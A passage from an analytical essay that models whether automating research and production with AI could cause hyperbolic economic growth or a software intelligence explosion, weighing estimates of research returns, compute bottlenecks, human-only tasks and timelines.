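The table shows how much the requirement changes with r, when α starts at 0.4 and AI does all research.

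| r | α needed | Production work AI must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0.79 | 65% |
| 0.32 | 0.68 | 47% |
| 0.43 | 0.57 | 28% |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | none |

For automated research to be enough on its own, r would have to be almost twice Bloom and colleagues' estimate. None of the corrections above is that large, though several errors in the same direction could add up to that much.

The value of α is uncertain too. Erdil and colleagues point out that the income-share method gives the wrong value if the accounts miss some pay, if firms have market power, or if production needs inputs such as land. Some of the 40% that doesn't go to workers is rent on land or profit from market power, neither of which is a return on machines. Erdil and Besiroglu put capital's share at 0.3 in a calculation elsewhere in their paper. With that share, AI would have to do 54% of production work instead of 47%.

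### Returns to software research

In the software loop, AI research improves the programs that do the research, so r itself has to exceed 1. Erdil and colleagues had unusually good data for Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have updated frequently since 2013. They measured progress by how much less computing the program needed to play equally well. Progress was fairly steady except for a jump in 2020, when Stockfish adopted neural networks. They estimated r at 0.825, below the threshold. They also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and programs that solve logical and optimisation problems. Those estimates were very uncertain, and their results as a whole are compatible with an r of about 1.

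Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, added language models. They measured research effort by the number of published papers and compared it with how quickly the computing needed for a given result had fallen. Their central estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models are all above 1, and Davidson and colleagues give the range as 1.2 to 1.8. The uncertainty is again large enough to include values below 1.

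Counting papers misses research that comes from other fields. For instance, the residual connections in language models came largely from computer vision. So Ho and Whitfill also estimated OpenAI's research effort from its staff and computing. These are their estimates in continuous growth rates, which are higher than the usual rates when growth is this fast.

| | Growth rate per year | Multiplied each year by |
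|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Compute | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Staff | 0.85 | 2.3 |

OpenAI spent about two thirds of its research budget on compute and one third on people. If a company spends its money efficiently, these shares also measure how much each input contributes to research effort. On that assumption, research effort grew at a rate of (2/3)·1.3 + (1/3)·0.85 = 1.15, and r is 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96.

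This figure excludes academic research, which OpenAI also uses. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI has, so including it would lower the estimated growth of effort and raise r. The estimate also assumes that software has improved at a constant rate, which is wrong if models trained to reason at length sped up that improvement, as Ho and Whitfill suspect.

An r close to 1 still leaves the software loop well short of its threshold, because compute makes up two thirds of the measured research effort. Compute is fixed in the software loop, so when better software gives the company more AI researchers, they have to share the same chips for their experiments. If research effort is L^(1/3)·K^(2/3), where L is the work of researchers and K is compute for experiments, doubling the researchers raises effort by only 26%. The condition becomes r/3 > 1, and Ho and Whitfill conclude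 that all their estimates fall short. The range of 1.2 to 1.8 falls to between 0.4 and 0.6, and the OpenAI estimate to 0.32.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. It compares progress in AI software with growth in the number of human researchers and finds that software has probably improved faster, so r is probably above 1. Dividing OpenAI's software progress by its staff growth alone gives a similar result, 1.3. But this credits the staff with all the progress that came from more chips. If compute contributed two thirds of research effort, additional staff alone would have had only about a quarter of that effect.

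Forethought recognises that fixed compute limits the number of experiments, but replies that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many equally useful experiments, effective compute for experiments rises along with the number of AI researchers, and the condition is again r > 1. This argument works for experiments that can be made smaller, but fails if a new method has to be tested in a training run as large as the company's biggest, because companies may use every gain in efficiency to make those runs larger.

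### Thresholds when output and chips are part of the loop

Davidson and colleagues combine these estimates in their network model. Their thresholds correspond to returns of 1 in software, 5 in chips and 0.32 in general technology. With α at 0.4, and AI doing the same share f of the work in all three research fields and in production, the condition derived earlier becomes

f · (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.32/0.6) > 1

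The four terms stand for production, software, chips and general technology. They add up to 7.53, so growth becomes hyperbolic once AI does 13% of the work in all four areas, compared with the 65% required in the one-sector model.

Chips contribute 5 of the 7.53. Automating 20% of chip research alone is exactly enough to reach the threshold, because 1% more AI labour then means 0.2% more chip research, and so 1% better chips, which run 1% more AI labour. Software research has to be fully automated to reach the threshold by itself. The table shows how the required shares change if the returns to chip research, r_H, are lower. The column for r_H = 5 gives the thresholds Davidson and colleagues report, and the others follow from the same condition.

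| What AI partly automates | r_H = 5 | r_H = 2.5 | r_H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research and production | 13% | 20% | 28% |
| Software and chip research | 17% | 29% | 50% |
| Chip research | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| Software research | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The returns to software matter much less for the combined threshold. Raising them from 1 to 1.8, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, lowers the 13% in the table only to 12%.

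There is good reason to doubt that r_H is 5. Bloom and colleagues measured the number of transistors on a chip, but the model uses the amount of compute that a given investment buys, which may grow at a different rate. If it grew half as fast as the number of transistors, r_H would be 2.5.

Chip designers have also relied for decades on design software running on ever faster computers. Bloom and colleagues convert all research spending into researchers at current wages, so their measure doesn't capture how much more computing each dollar buys. If computers contributed 20% of research effort and improved by 35% a year, while the rest of the effort grew by 7%, total effort would have grown by nearly 13% a year, which gives an r_H of about 2.8. For chip research to pass the threshold alone, AI and other software would have to do about 36% of it, not 20%.

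The steady pace of Moore's law supports the same conclusion. If computers had done 20% of chip research and r_H were 5, chips should have kept improving at a constant rate without any growth in the number of researchers. Instead, research effort had to rise 18-fold to sustain that rate. So either computers did much less than 20% of the research, or r_H is lower than 5.

The need for experiments changes the result less in this model than in the software loop, because output and better chips can supply more compute. If AI does all software research and 5% of everything else, the sum in the condition is 1 + 0.05·6.53, or 1.33, well above the threshold. If two thirds of software research effort comes from experimental compute and r_S = 1, then 1% more compute leads to 1.5% better software and so to 2.5% more AI labour. This labour, working on chips, production and general technology, raises compute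 by 0.82%, less than the initial 1%, so the loop falls short of the threshold. To reach it, AI needs to do only a little over 6% of the work in the other sectors, instead of 5%.

### How much of research can output already buy?

Most of these thresholds depend on f, which is hard to observe. Economists usually infer it from spending, assuming as before that laboratories spend efficiently. Under that assumption, a laboratory that spends 30% of its budget on equipment has an f of 0.3.

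Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) found in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* that computer vision research using deep learning, the technique behind current AI, was much more capital-intensive than nearly all other kinds of US research. They estimate that if deep learning changed other fields in the same way, US productivity growth could double.

With Bloom and colleagues' returns, the one-sector model's long-run growth rate can double only if almost all research inputs become purchasable. For example, when r is 0.32 and α is 0.4, raising f from 0.2 to 0.7 increases long-run growth by about 40%. If r were 0.6, the same change would more than double it.

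AI companies already have a high f by the spending measure. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute makes up 59% to 75% of OpenAI's research costs. Most of this compute ran experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. An f of about two thirds therefore means that people designed experiments that used a lot of chips, not that AI did two thirds of the research.

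According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers estimated in 2026 that its Claude models made them about four times as productive. Its engineers each added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview chose better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

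These numbers measure how much AI helps or how good it is, but none of them is f, the percentage by which research effort would rise if the company ran 1% more AI. Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code and half thinking about results, and AI writes the code four times as fast. Her projects now take 62.5% as long as before, so she completes 1.6 times as many. If the company then doubles the compute for writing code, and this doubles the coding speed, she completes only 11% more projects. That doubling implies an f of only about 0.15, even though AI writes all the code, which used to be half of her work.

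Counting lines of code can mislead further, because AI may write longer programs or ones that nobody would have bothered to write before. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

Spending on AI researchers would be more informative, but no AI company publishes it. OpenAI has said only that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in the six months before July 2026. The share was therefore at most 1% at the start of that period, and it could now be anywhere from a few per cent to most of the total.

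### Is the software loop strong enough today?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid needing f by asking how much a better model adds to research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that the research organisation Epoch AI built from the results of many benchmarks. Their condition multiplies the effect of research effort on algorithms, the effect of better algorithms on capability, and the effect of greater capability on research effort.

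They set the effect of research effort on algorithms, r, to 1, because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year and research inputs have also roughly tripled. For the effect of algorithms on capability, they use the relation between training compute and the index. A small percentage increase in training compute raises the index by about 0.065 points for each per cent, and they assume that more efficient algorithms have the same effect. The condition is then

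1 · x · 6.5 > 1

where x is the proportional rise in research effort for one more point on the index. It has to be more than 0.15, or about 15%.

To see whether x reaches the threshold, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If AI had no effect on productivity at the start and made researchers four times as productive by the end, each point added about 9%. Reaching the threshold would have required the same 16 points to raise research effort almost twelvefold. Even 9% is a generous estimate, because the fourfold figure is probably too high and covers only the tasks researchers do, not all of research effort. But x is probably rising, since recent models have added much more to research than early ones did.

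The paper also suggests estimating x from budgets, by multiplying the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers by a number that measures how far greater capability can replace additional copies. Older estimates put this number between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, the condition requires AI researchers to account for just over half of all research spending. At 0.15, x would fall slightly short even if they took the entire budget. If their share were 10%, x would be 1.5% to 3%, well below the 9% from the productivity survey.

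But the result depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain, which covers only the initial phase of training, though they also list estimates of 3.5-fold to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. If algorithms improved tenfold a year and research effort grew as they assume, r would double to 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% observed. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that effort has recently grown faster than they assume.

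Their calibration also leaves out the loop through output. We can roughly estimate its contribution for a single company using the three-part condition from the previous section. At 9% per point, the software loop contributes about 0.56 of the required 1. If each year training compute grows 4.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient, capability rises by about 17 points a year. AI companies' revenue triples each year, or grows about 6.5% per point. If better models caused all of that growth, spending the added revenue on larger training runs would contribute 0.42 and spending it on more research compute about 0.28, bringing the total to 1.26.

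The company would then be past the threshold, but not all revenue growth comes from better models. Some customers would have adopted existing models anyway, and others came from competitors. The total exceeds 1 only if greater capability caused more than about three fifths of the growth. This calculation also assumes that the fourfold productivity estimate is correct. The software loop alone appears too weak, but the evidence does not rule out acceleration through software and revenue together.

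### Would AI researchers have the same returns?

Every estimate of r above comes from human-led research whose inputs grew gradually. In Bloom and colleagues' data for chips, research effort took four decades to grow 18-fold. A company that automated its research might increase its research labour by that much within months. Ho and Whitfill doubt that the idea production function would hold for such a jump. Under the equation, enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in five minutes, but real researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries can only come after others.

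AI researchers might also duplicate one another's work more than people do, because copies of one model have the same training and may try the same ideas. If λ were 0.5 for AI and 0.75 for people, r would be a third lower for AI. Cunningham and colleagues mention widespread informal reports that AI systems working alone on an algorithm soon reach diminishing returns. That may be because they find the easy improvements quickly and then lack the judgement to look elsewhere. If so, better models could have higher returns.

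More capable AI researchers could raise the returns, as noted for the software loop, but nobody knows how to convert intelligence into an equivalent number of researchers. However, r could be lower if it measured how much research raises intelligence instead of efficiency, because intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly than the efficiency of algorithms.

Experiments could settle some of this before full automation. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how many useful algorithms they find. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the AI labour available to research teams in the same way. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

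## Tasks and resources that output cannot buy

The thresholds so far apply when f, the accumulable share of research, is constant. With f = 0.5, every hundredfold increase in equipment multiplies research effort by ten, no matter how few scientists there are to use it. If some research tasks need people, adding equipment alone can't keep multiplying research effort this way indefinitely.

How long it goes on depends on the elasticity of substitution, θ. When AI labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to human labour, research laboratories use θ% more of it per human researcher. If θ is 1, the lower price and the larger quantity cancel out, so AI's share of the research budget stays constant, and so does f. If θ is below 1, the quantity rises by less than the price falls, so AI's share of the budget shrinks as AI becomes more abundant, and f shrinks too.

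### When AI labour outgrows human labour

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides AI research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. Aghion and colleagues, and later Charles Jones and Chris Tonetti, used similar models for the whole economy. Let q be the share of tasks that only people can do, N the amount of AI labour and L the amount of human labour. With θ = 0.5, and enough AI labour to do all the other tasks, research effort is given by

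1/R = (1−q)²/N + q²/L

More AI labour shrinks the first term toward zero but leaves the second unchanged. The table shows research effort if AI can do half of the tasks, as a multiple of what the same people could do without AI.

| AI labour per unit of human labour | Research effort | f |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 3.64 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 3.96 | 0.01 |

Research effort never exceeds 4. At a ratio of 100, increasing AI labour by 1% raises research effort by only 0.01%, although AI still does half of the tasks. With f constant at 0.5, research effort would have risen tenfold between the first row and the last, but here it only doubles.

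An economy can therefore start above the threshold for hyperbolic growth and later fall below it. Suppose that returns to research are r = 0.32, Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the US economy, and that α is 0.9 because AI already does most production work. With σ = 1, the sum in the combined-returns inequality is 0.9 + 0.5·0.32 = 1.06 when AI labour equals human labour. It falls to 0.93, below the threshold of 1, when there is ten times as much AI labour as human labour. Growth would accelerate until AI labour reached about 2.2 times human labour, and then begin to slow.

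Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". In their example, an AI system runs two algorithms, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. If each uses half of the computing power, even a perfect improvement to one can only double overall efficiency. A spurt can also end because an algorithm is close to its limit. For instance, a program that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that take few resources to check, such as making a trained model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

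### Partial automation and long-run growth

Aghion and colleagues consider the case where AI permanently takes over a fixed fraction of research tasks, θ is below 1, and machines keep accumulating. Machines eventually become so plentiful that only the number of researchers limits research. The flow of new ideas is then proportional to what those researchers can do, multiplied by a constant that reflects how many tasks are automated. The constant raises the level of knowledge, but the long-run growth rate is still r·n, as it was without automation.

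The rise in the level can be large. When AI does half of the tasks and θ is 0.5, research effort eventually quadruples. With r = 0.32, knowledge ends up 4^0.32, or about 1.6, times as high as it would otherwise have been. If AI did 90% of the tasks, research effort would rise 100-fold and knowledge would end up 4.4 times as high. Output per person rises in the same proportion if σ is 1 and production uses only people and ideas.

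The same thing can happen in production, where it lowers α. William Baumol observed in the 1960s that industries with rapid productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while services whose productivity grows slowly take up more of it. When θ is below 1, machine-made goods become cheap, and people spend a smaller share of their income on them. Aghion and colleagues call this a "weak link" economy, because essential tasks that are hard to improve determine total output. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, until people do almost none. Capital's share of income still settles at about one third, and growth at a constant rate.

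They give two reasons to take θ below 1 seriously. The first is that if θ were above 1, research could do without people, and ordinary accumulation of machines would be enough for explosive growth even if AI never learned another task. The second is that computers have become about 10^11 times as fast since the Second World War, but economic growth has not accelerated. Neither argument establishes how far below 1 θ is. Those computers could also do only a narrow range of tasks, so their history supports the weak-link view mainly for AI with similar gaps.

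Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, keep people essential in a different way. In their main simulations, AI makes researchers more productive but never replaces them, and the number of researchers follows the population. General knowledge and AI knowledge each raise the productivity of researchers working on the other. The simulations use λ = 0.8 for both kinds of knowledge. In the baseline, φ is −2.1 for general knowledge, based on Bloom and colleagues' estimates for the US economy, and 0.6 for AI knowledge, based on their estimates for computer chips.

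If the population grows by 1% a year, growth in general knowledge settles at 1.6% a year and growth in AI knowledge at 5.2%. If the population shrinks by 1% a year, the formulas give −1.6% and −5.2%, but research in this model never destroys knowledge, so growth would instead fall toward zero. In a simulation based on US population projections, AI knowledge first grows much faster than its long-run rate, but only for about ten years.

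In the five scenarios that Almeida and colleagues compare, growth explodes only if φ is above 1 for at least one kind of knowledge. They cite Klüppel and Knott's study of company research, which puts φ between 1.02 and 1.24. But with φ above 1, growth would have accelerated even without AI, which does not fit the long record of steady US growth.

The model is less restrictive than these scenarios suggest. We can trace growth round a loop, as in the one-sector model. Each pass from general knowledge to AI knowledge and back multiplies growth by the product of the returns in the two fields, which in the baseline is (0.8/3.1)·(0.8/0.4) = 0.52. If the product exceeded 1, growth would explode even with φ below 1 in both fields. The returns from the previous section, 0.32 for the economy and 5 for chips, give a product of 1.6, although halving the doubtful figure for chips lowers it to 0.8. Output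 buys no researchers in this model, so its results are weak evidence about an economy in which it does.

### How fast automation has to go

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, whose network model produced the thresholds for several sectors, answer the weak-link argument by arguing that the share of tasks AI performs may not stay at half. If that share keeps rising as AI labour grows, f need not fall.

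To find the required speed, we can compare AI's weight in research with that of people. In the task model, the ratio is

f/(1−f) = [(1−q)/q]^(1/θ) · (N/L)^(−(1−θ)/θ)

As AI labour grows relative to human labour, the last factor falls. To keep f constant, (1−q)/q must rise in proportion to (N/L)^(1−θ). Once q is small, the share of tasks not yet automated must therefore shrink at (1−θ) times the growth rate of the ratio of AI labour to human labour. Davidson and colleagues find that the threshold for hyperbolic growth still holds if automation is at least this fast.

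The next table again uses θ = 0.5. It shows how small the human-only share must become to keep f at 0.5, and how much research effort this yields compared with leaving half the tasks to people.

| AI labour per unit of human labour | Human-only share needed | Research effort | Research effort if half the tasks stay human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 24% | 8.7 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 9% | 61 | 4.0 |
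| 10,000 | 1% | 5,100 | 4.0 |

Between the last two rows, AI labour rises 100-fold and research effort 84-fold. In the long run, research effort grows as fast as AI labour, just as it would if AI did every task. Because f is 0.5, more AI labour accounts for only half of that growth. The rest comes from people concentrating on fewer and fewer tasks.

Automation at a steady pace is not enough for hyperbolic growth. In another example by Aghion and colleagues, AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks each year. If that fraction is 2% and θ is 0.5, a fixed number of researchers accomplishes about 4% more each year, and with r = 0.32 knowledge grows exponentially, at 1.3% a year, without any population growth. When growth is hyperbolic, AI labour grows at an ever higher rate, so the fraction of remaining tasks that AI takes over each year must rise too. At θ = 0.5, the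 human-only share must shrink by about 5% a year when AI labour grows by 10% a year, and by about 16% a year once AI labour grows by 40% a year.

An explosion can still happen with slower automation, but it needs higher returns to research. If the human-only share shrinks half as fast as Davidson and colleagues require, research effort in the long run grows half as fast as AI labour. For an explosion in the software loop, r would then have to exceed 2 instead of 1.

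Tadepalli turns this into two conditions for the software loop, with both compute and the number of people fixed. Better AI improves what Tadepalli calls efficiency (how much research each chip does on tasks AI can already do) and capability (which tasks AI can do). The returns to each are the percentage gain from 1% more cumulative research, adjusted for duplicated work. For capability, the gain is in the most research that the human-only tasks would allow if AI labour were unlimited. Growth is hyperbolic only if both returns exceed 1, because efficiency gains alone are limited by the tasks AI can't do, and capability gains alone spread a fixed amount of AI labour over more tasks.

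Many earlier models add up all research effort as if it were one kind. Tadepalli objects that in those models, some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In the same models, enough copies of a weak AI system could replace a strong one. In a model that divides research into separate tasks, adding copies of a weak system doesn't increase the range of tasks it can do.

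The capability estimates start from measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and the length of task that AI systems complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every four to seven months. Tadepalli combines this trend with the distribution of task lengths to estimate how quickly the human-only share shrinks, using a θ of 0.61.

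| | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

On the central estimates, the human-only share is shrinking about three times as fast as the reply to the weak-link argument requires. The margin is narrower for efficiency, which has the lower returns in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations. Growth explodes in 49% of the simulations. That percentage depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. Growth explodes in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency improvement, and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

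The capability estimate assumes that AI can take over a task once it completes the task half of the time, which isn't necessarily true. It also assumes that very long tasks become rarer according to a fixed formula, and that AI will keep taking over the remaining tasks at the same pace relative to its own progress, however few are left.

That last assumption fails if some tasks always need people. In Tadepalli's equations, the share of tasks that only people can do approaches zero without ever reaching it, which is enough for hyperbolic growth. If that share instead levels off above zero, automation can no longer offset the growth of AI labour. The weight f then falls toward zero, and growth eventually returns to a pace limited by the number of people.

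The ceiling on research effort may still be very high. With L people and a permanent human-only share q, research effort can't exceed L · q^(−1/(1−θ)). If people always have to do 1% of the tasks and θ is 0.5, this limit is 10,000 times what they could do without AI. With r = 0.32, knowledge would end up 19 times as high as otherwise. Growth could accelerate for a long time before the last 1% of tasks stopped the acceleration.

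A task that always needs people could also limit growth by making research unprofitable. In an appendix, Aghion and colleagues describe a case in which each innovation replaces an earlier one and takes two steps, one done by machines and one by people. If AI makes the first step almost instantaneous, each new product soon loses its market to the next. The reward for human research then falls toward zero, people stop doing it, and growth tapers off. This assumes that people do research for private profit, so public funding could prevent it.

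### Land, energy and materials

Even an economy that needs no human labour needs land and raw materials. Let x be the share in production of inputs whose supply cannot be increased by spending output, such as land in the Malthusian economy. Energy is only partly such an input, because an economy can use output to build power stations and solar panels. Only the sites, sunlight and fuel deposits they depend on count towards x. Construction time instead affects how soon growth accelerates.

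Suppose the fixed inputs' share, x, is 10%, and it reduces the shares of conventional capital and labour proportionally, from 40% and 60% to 36% and 54%. When AI can do all of labour's tasks, 1% more AI labour directly raises output by 0.54%. Conventional capital then grows with output, which multiplies the effect by 1/(1−0.36), to 0.84%. Without the fixed inputs, the total effect would be 0.6/(1−0.4), or 1%. A 10% share for fixed inputs therefore lowers the weight of automated production in the network condition from 1 to 0.84.

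This hardly matters as long as research on chips has high returns. If AI does the same share of the work in production and in all three research fields, the share required for hyperbolic growth rises from 13.3% to 13.6%. If the returns to chip research are 1 instead of 5, the required share rises from 28% to 30%.

In the one-sector model, the limit is easy to find. If AI does all work in production and research, α is 1−x, and the combined-returns inequality with σ = 1 becomes 1 − x + r > 1, or

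r > x

With r = 0.32, growth is hyperbolic if x, the share of fixed inputs in production, is less than 32%. If research needs these inputs in the same proportion, the condition becomes (1−x)(1+r) > 1, and the limit drops to 24%. The condition r > x also determined whether growth was hyperbolic in the Malthusian economy. If x were one third, as assumed there, the modern r would be slightly too low to satisfy it.

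A constant x again assumes that θ is 1, this time between fixed resources and all other inputs. If θ is 0.5, a resource that starts with a 10% share of production reaches 31% once all other inputs have quadrupled relative to it. Soon afterwards, its share passes the 32% limit and growth stops accelerating. Technology can delay this by getting more out of each hectare or tonne. Aghion and colleagues note that farming's share of output is falling toward zero, although farming depends on land more than most industries do.

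Other resources may be harder to save. Aghion and colleagues contrast the enormous gains in computing speed with the modest gains in power station efficiency. Carnot's theorem limits how much of its heat a power station can turn into work. If AI raised productivity without limit in most tasks but could not improve a few constrained by physical laws, those few would determine how much the economy could produce.

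### Compute for experiments

In the software loop, the scarce input may be compute for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out how the condition for an explosion depends on θ, here the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experimental compute. The paper assumes that AI can fully replace human researchers.

- If θ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a lack of experiments, and the condition is r > 1, as before.
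- If θ is exactly 1, only labour's share of research effort counts. With a share of one third, the condition is r/3 > 1, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation.
- If θ is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort, and growth can explode only if φ is above 1.

The height of the ceiling depends strongly on θ. Suppose experimental compute starts with two thirds of the weight in research effort. Unlimited AI labour could then raise research effort by only 50% if θ = 0.5, but 38-fold if θ = 0.9. The software loop eventually slows down in both cases, but in the second, a great deal of progress could come first.

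To estimate θ, Whitfill and Wu use 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, these data give a θ of 2.58, which would mean that labour and compute replace each other easily. But experiments may have to grow along with the largest AI models. When the calculation counts experiments of nearly that size instead of raw compute, θ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A θ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

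The data don't show which of the two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. They acknowledge that this in effect holds the number of large experiments constant, which could badly distort the second estimate. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio never changed, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. Cunningham and colleagues consider the findings inconclusive.

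A shortage of compute that stops the software loop need not stop a loop that includes output, because output can buy chips. To take an extreme case, suppose AI does all software research, but experiments limit it so strictly that research effort grows only as fast as compute. Then 1% more compute leads to r_S% better software. AI labour, which is compute times software efficiency, rises by (1 + r_S)%. If AI does a share f_Y of production tasks, output rises by f_Y·(1 + r_S)%, and so does the compute it pays for. Growth is hyperbolic if

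f_Y · (1 + r_S) > 1

When r_S is 1, AI has to do more than half of the production tasks. If AI also does part of the research on chips and general technology, 7.7% of the work in those fields and in production is enough, given the returns from the previous section. The earlier calculation, which held experiments at two thirds of research effort, gave a little over 6%. If the returns to chip research are 1 instead of 5, the requirement is about 20%. These figures assume a θ of 1 between AI and people outside software research, so they don't resolve the weak-link problem there.

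Buying compute would help less if useful experiments have to be almost as large as a company's biggest training run. A company that doubles both its research compute and the size of that run can run no more such experiments than before. Research effort would then stay below a ceiling even as output paid for more chips. The company could instead keep its largest run the same size and spend the extra compute on more experiments, but it would give up the gains from training larger models. Whitfill and Wu also allow for experiments at a small fraction of full size, such as a thousandth. A constant fraction does not remove the ceiling, but AI researchers could keep raising it if they learned to draw reliable conclusions from experiments at ever smaller fractions of full size.

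## How long hyperbolic growth would take to show

The combined-returns inequality determines whether growth in the model accelerates without limit, but this acceleration can take centuries longer in one economy that satisfies the inequality than in another. The timing depends on how strongly growth feeds back on itself and on the economy's initial growth rate.

### From the inequality to a date

Suppose AI does all research and most production, so that f = 1 and α = 0.8. Let σ and λ also be 1, and let 1−φ be 3.1, Bloom and colleagues' figure for the US economy. The sum in the inequality is then 1.12, which is safely above the threshold. The formula for the strength of the feedback gives

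ε = (1 − 0.2·3.1) / (1 + 0.2) ≈ 0.32

and knowledge becomes infinite after 1/(ε·g₀) years. If knowledge grows by 1% a year at first, that date is 316 years away. If it grows by 10% a year, the date is 32 years away.

In the slower case, few people would notice the acceleration during their lifetimes. Output starts growing by 3.7% a year and after ten years grows by 3.9%, a difference that ordinary booms and recessions could easily hide. Growth reaches 5.5% after a century and 30% after 276 years.

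These dates assume that the economy starts on the path where the growth rates of capital and knowledge rise together, which in this example requires capital to grow 3.4 times as fast as knowledge. If knowledge grows by 1% a year but capital by only 1.5%, knowledge growth slows at first, and the model reaches the infinite value in about 600 years. If an investment boom has capital growing by 10% a year, the model reaches it in roughly 140 years.

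The table shows how the date depends on α when the rest of the example is unchanged and the economy starts on the common path. The last column gives the rise in output needed to double the growth rate.

| α | Years to infinite output, starting from 3% growth | Starting from 30% growth | Rise in output before growth doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1,990 | 199 | 10^18-fold |
| 0.8 | 393 | 39 | 3,500-fold |
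| 0.9 | 231 | 23 | 120-fold |
| 1.0 | 170 | 17 | 34-fold |

Just past the threshold of α = 0.68, growth accelerates so weakly that it hardly matters in practice. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues about their network model, likewise says that output may take many decades to diverge when the feedback is close to the threshold.

Even with research and production completely automated, an economy that starts at 3% growth takes 170 years to reach infinite output. But growth would probably start higher, because replacing human workers with cheap machines could itself raise it a great deal.

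### Why software could be faster

The software loop starts from much higher growth rates. The policy paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates how soon the loop could make AI progress ten times as fast as today. It averages Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and 1−φ = 1.01, or r of about 1.4. Each doubling of software efficiency then raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long.

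If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent pace for training efficiency, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, and what now takes a year would take about five weeks. The value would become infinite two months later. Under any power law, growth becomes ten times as fast when 90% of the time to the infinite date has passed.

The result depends on both λ and r. If λ were 0.75 and r stayed the same, the growth rate would take about two and a half years to rise tenfold. A method that estimates only r, such as dividing two growth rates, can therefore show whether the loop passes the threshold but not how quickly it runs. Cunningham and colleagues list measuring research returns away from the balanced growth path as an open problem for economists.

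Chan and colleagues also assume that experiments do not run short of compute. Ho and Whitfill calculated that such a shortage would push the software loop below the threshold.

### The simulations of the network model

In Davidson and colleagues' model, the additional compute comes from output and better chips. In their best-known simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in every other sector, and output becomes infinite within six years.

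Most of the speed comes from software. They set the returns to software research at about 1, so with a fixed stock of compute, software efficiency grows at a constant rate. That rate rises with compute, and if λ = 1, it doubles each time compute doubles. The world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022. At that pace, software's growth rate would be 64 times as high after three and a half years. With 5% automation elsewhere, the enormous AI workforce also raises output and improves chips, which supplies more compute and speeds up software further.

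The model reaches the infinite value after about 16 years if AI does 15% of the work in every sector, and about 9 years if it does 20%. One version of the paper swaps these two dates between its text and the note to its figure. Only the order given here makes sense, because more automation strengthens the feedback and so brings the date closer.

These two dates require very rapid growth from the start. On a path where all growth rates rise together, each quantity's growth rate multiplied by the number of years until it becomes infinite is constant. For output, with 15% automation and λ = 1 in every field, the constant is about 13. Output that becomes infinite in 16 years must therefore already be growing by more than 80% a year. Growth rates could start in other proportions, but an economy that starts at 3% growth would need an extraordinary expansion of compute to catch up. Davidson and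 colleagues call the investment rates behind the simulations unrealistic.

The simulation with 10% automation confirms how much the starting conditions matter. Ten per cent is below the 13% threshold, so growth must eventually fall back to a fixed multiple of population growth. Yet output still doubles every year, which an observer in that economy could easily mistake for hyperbolic growth.

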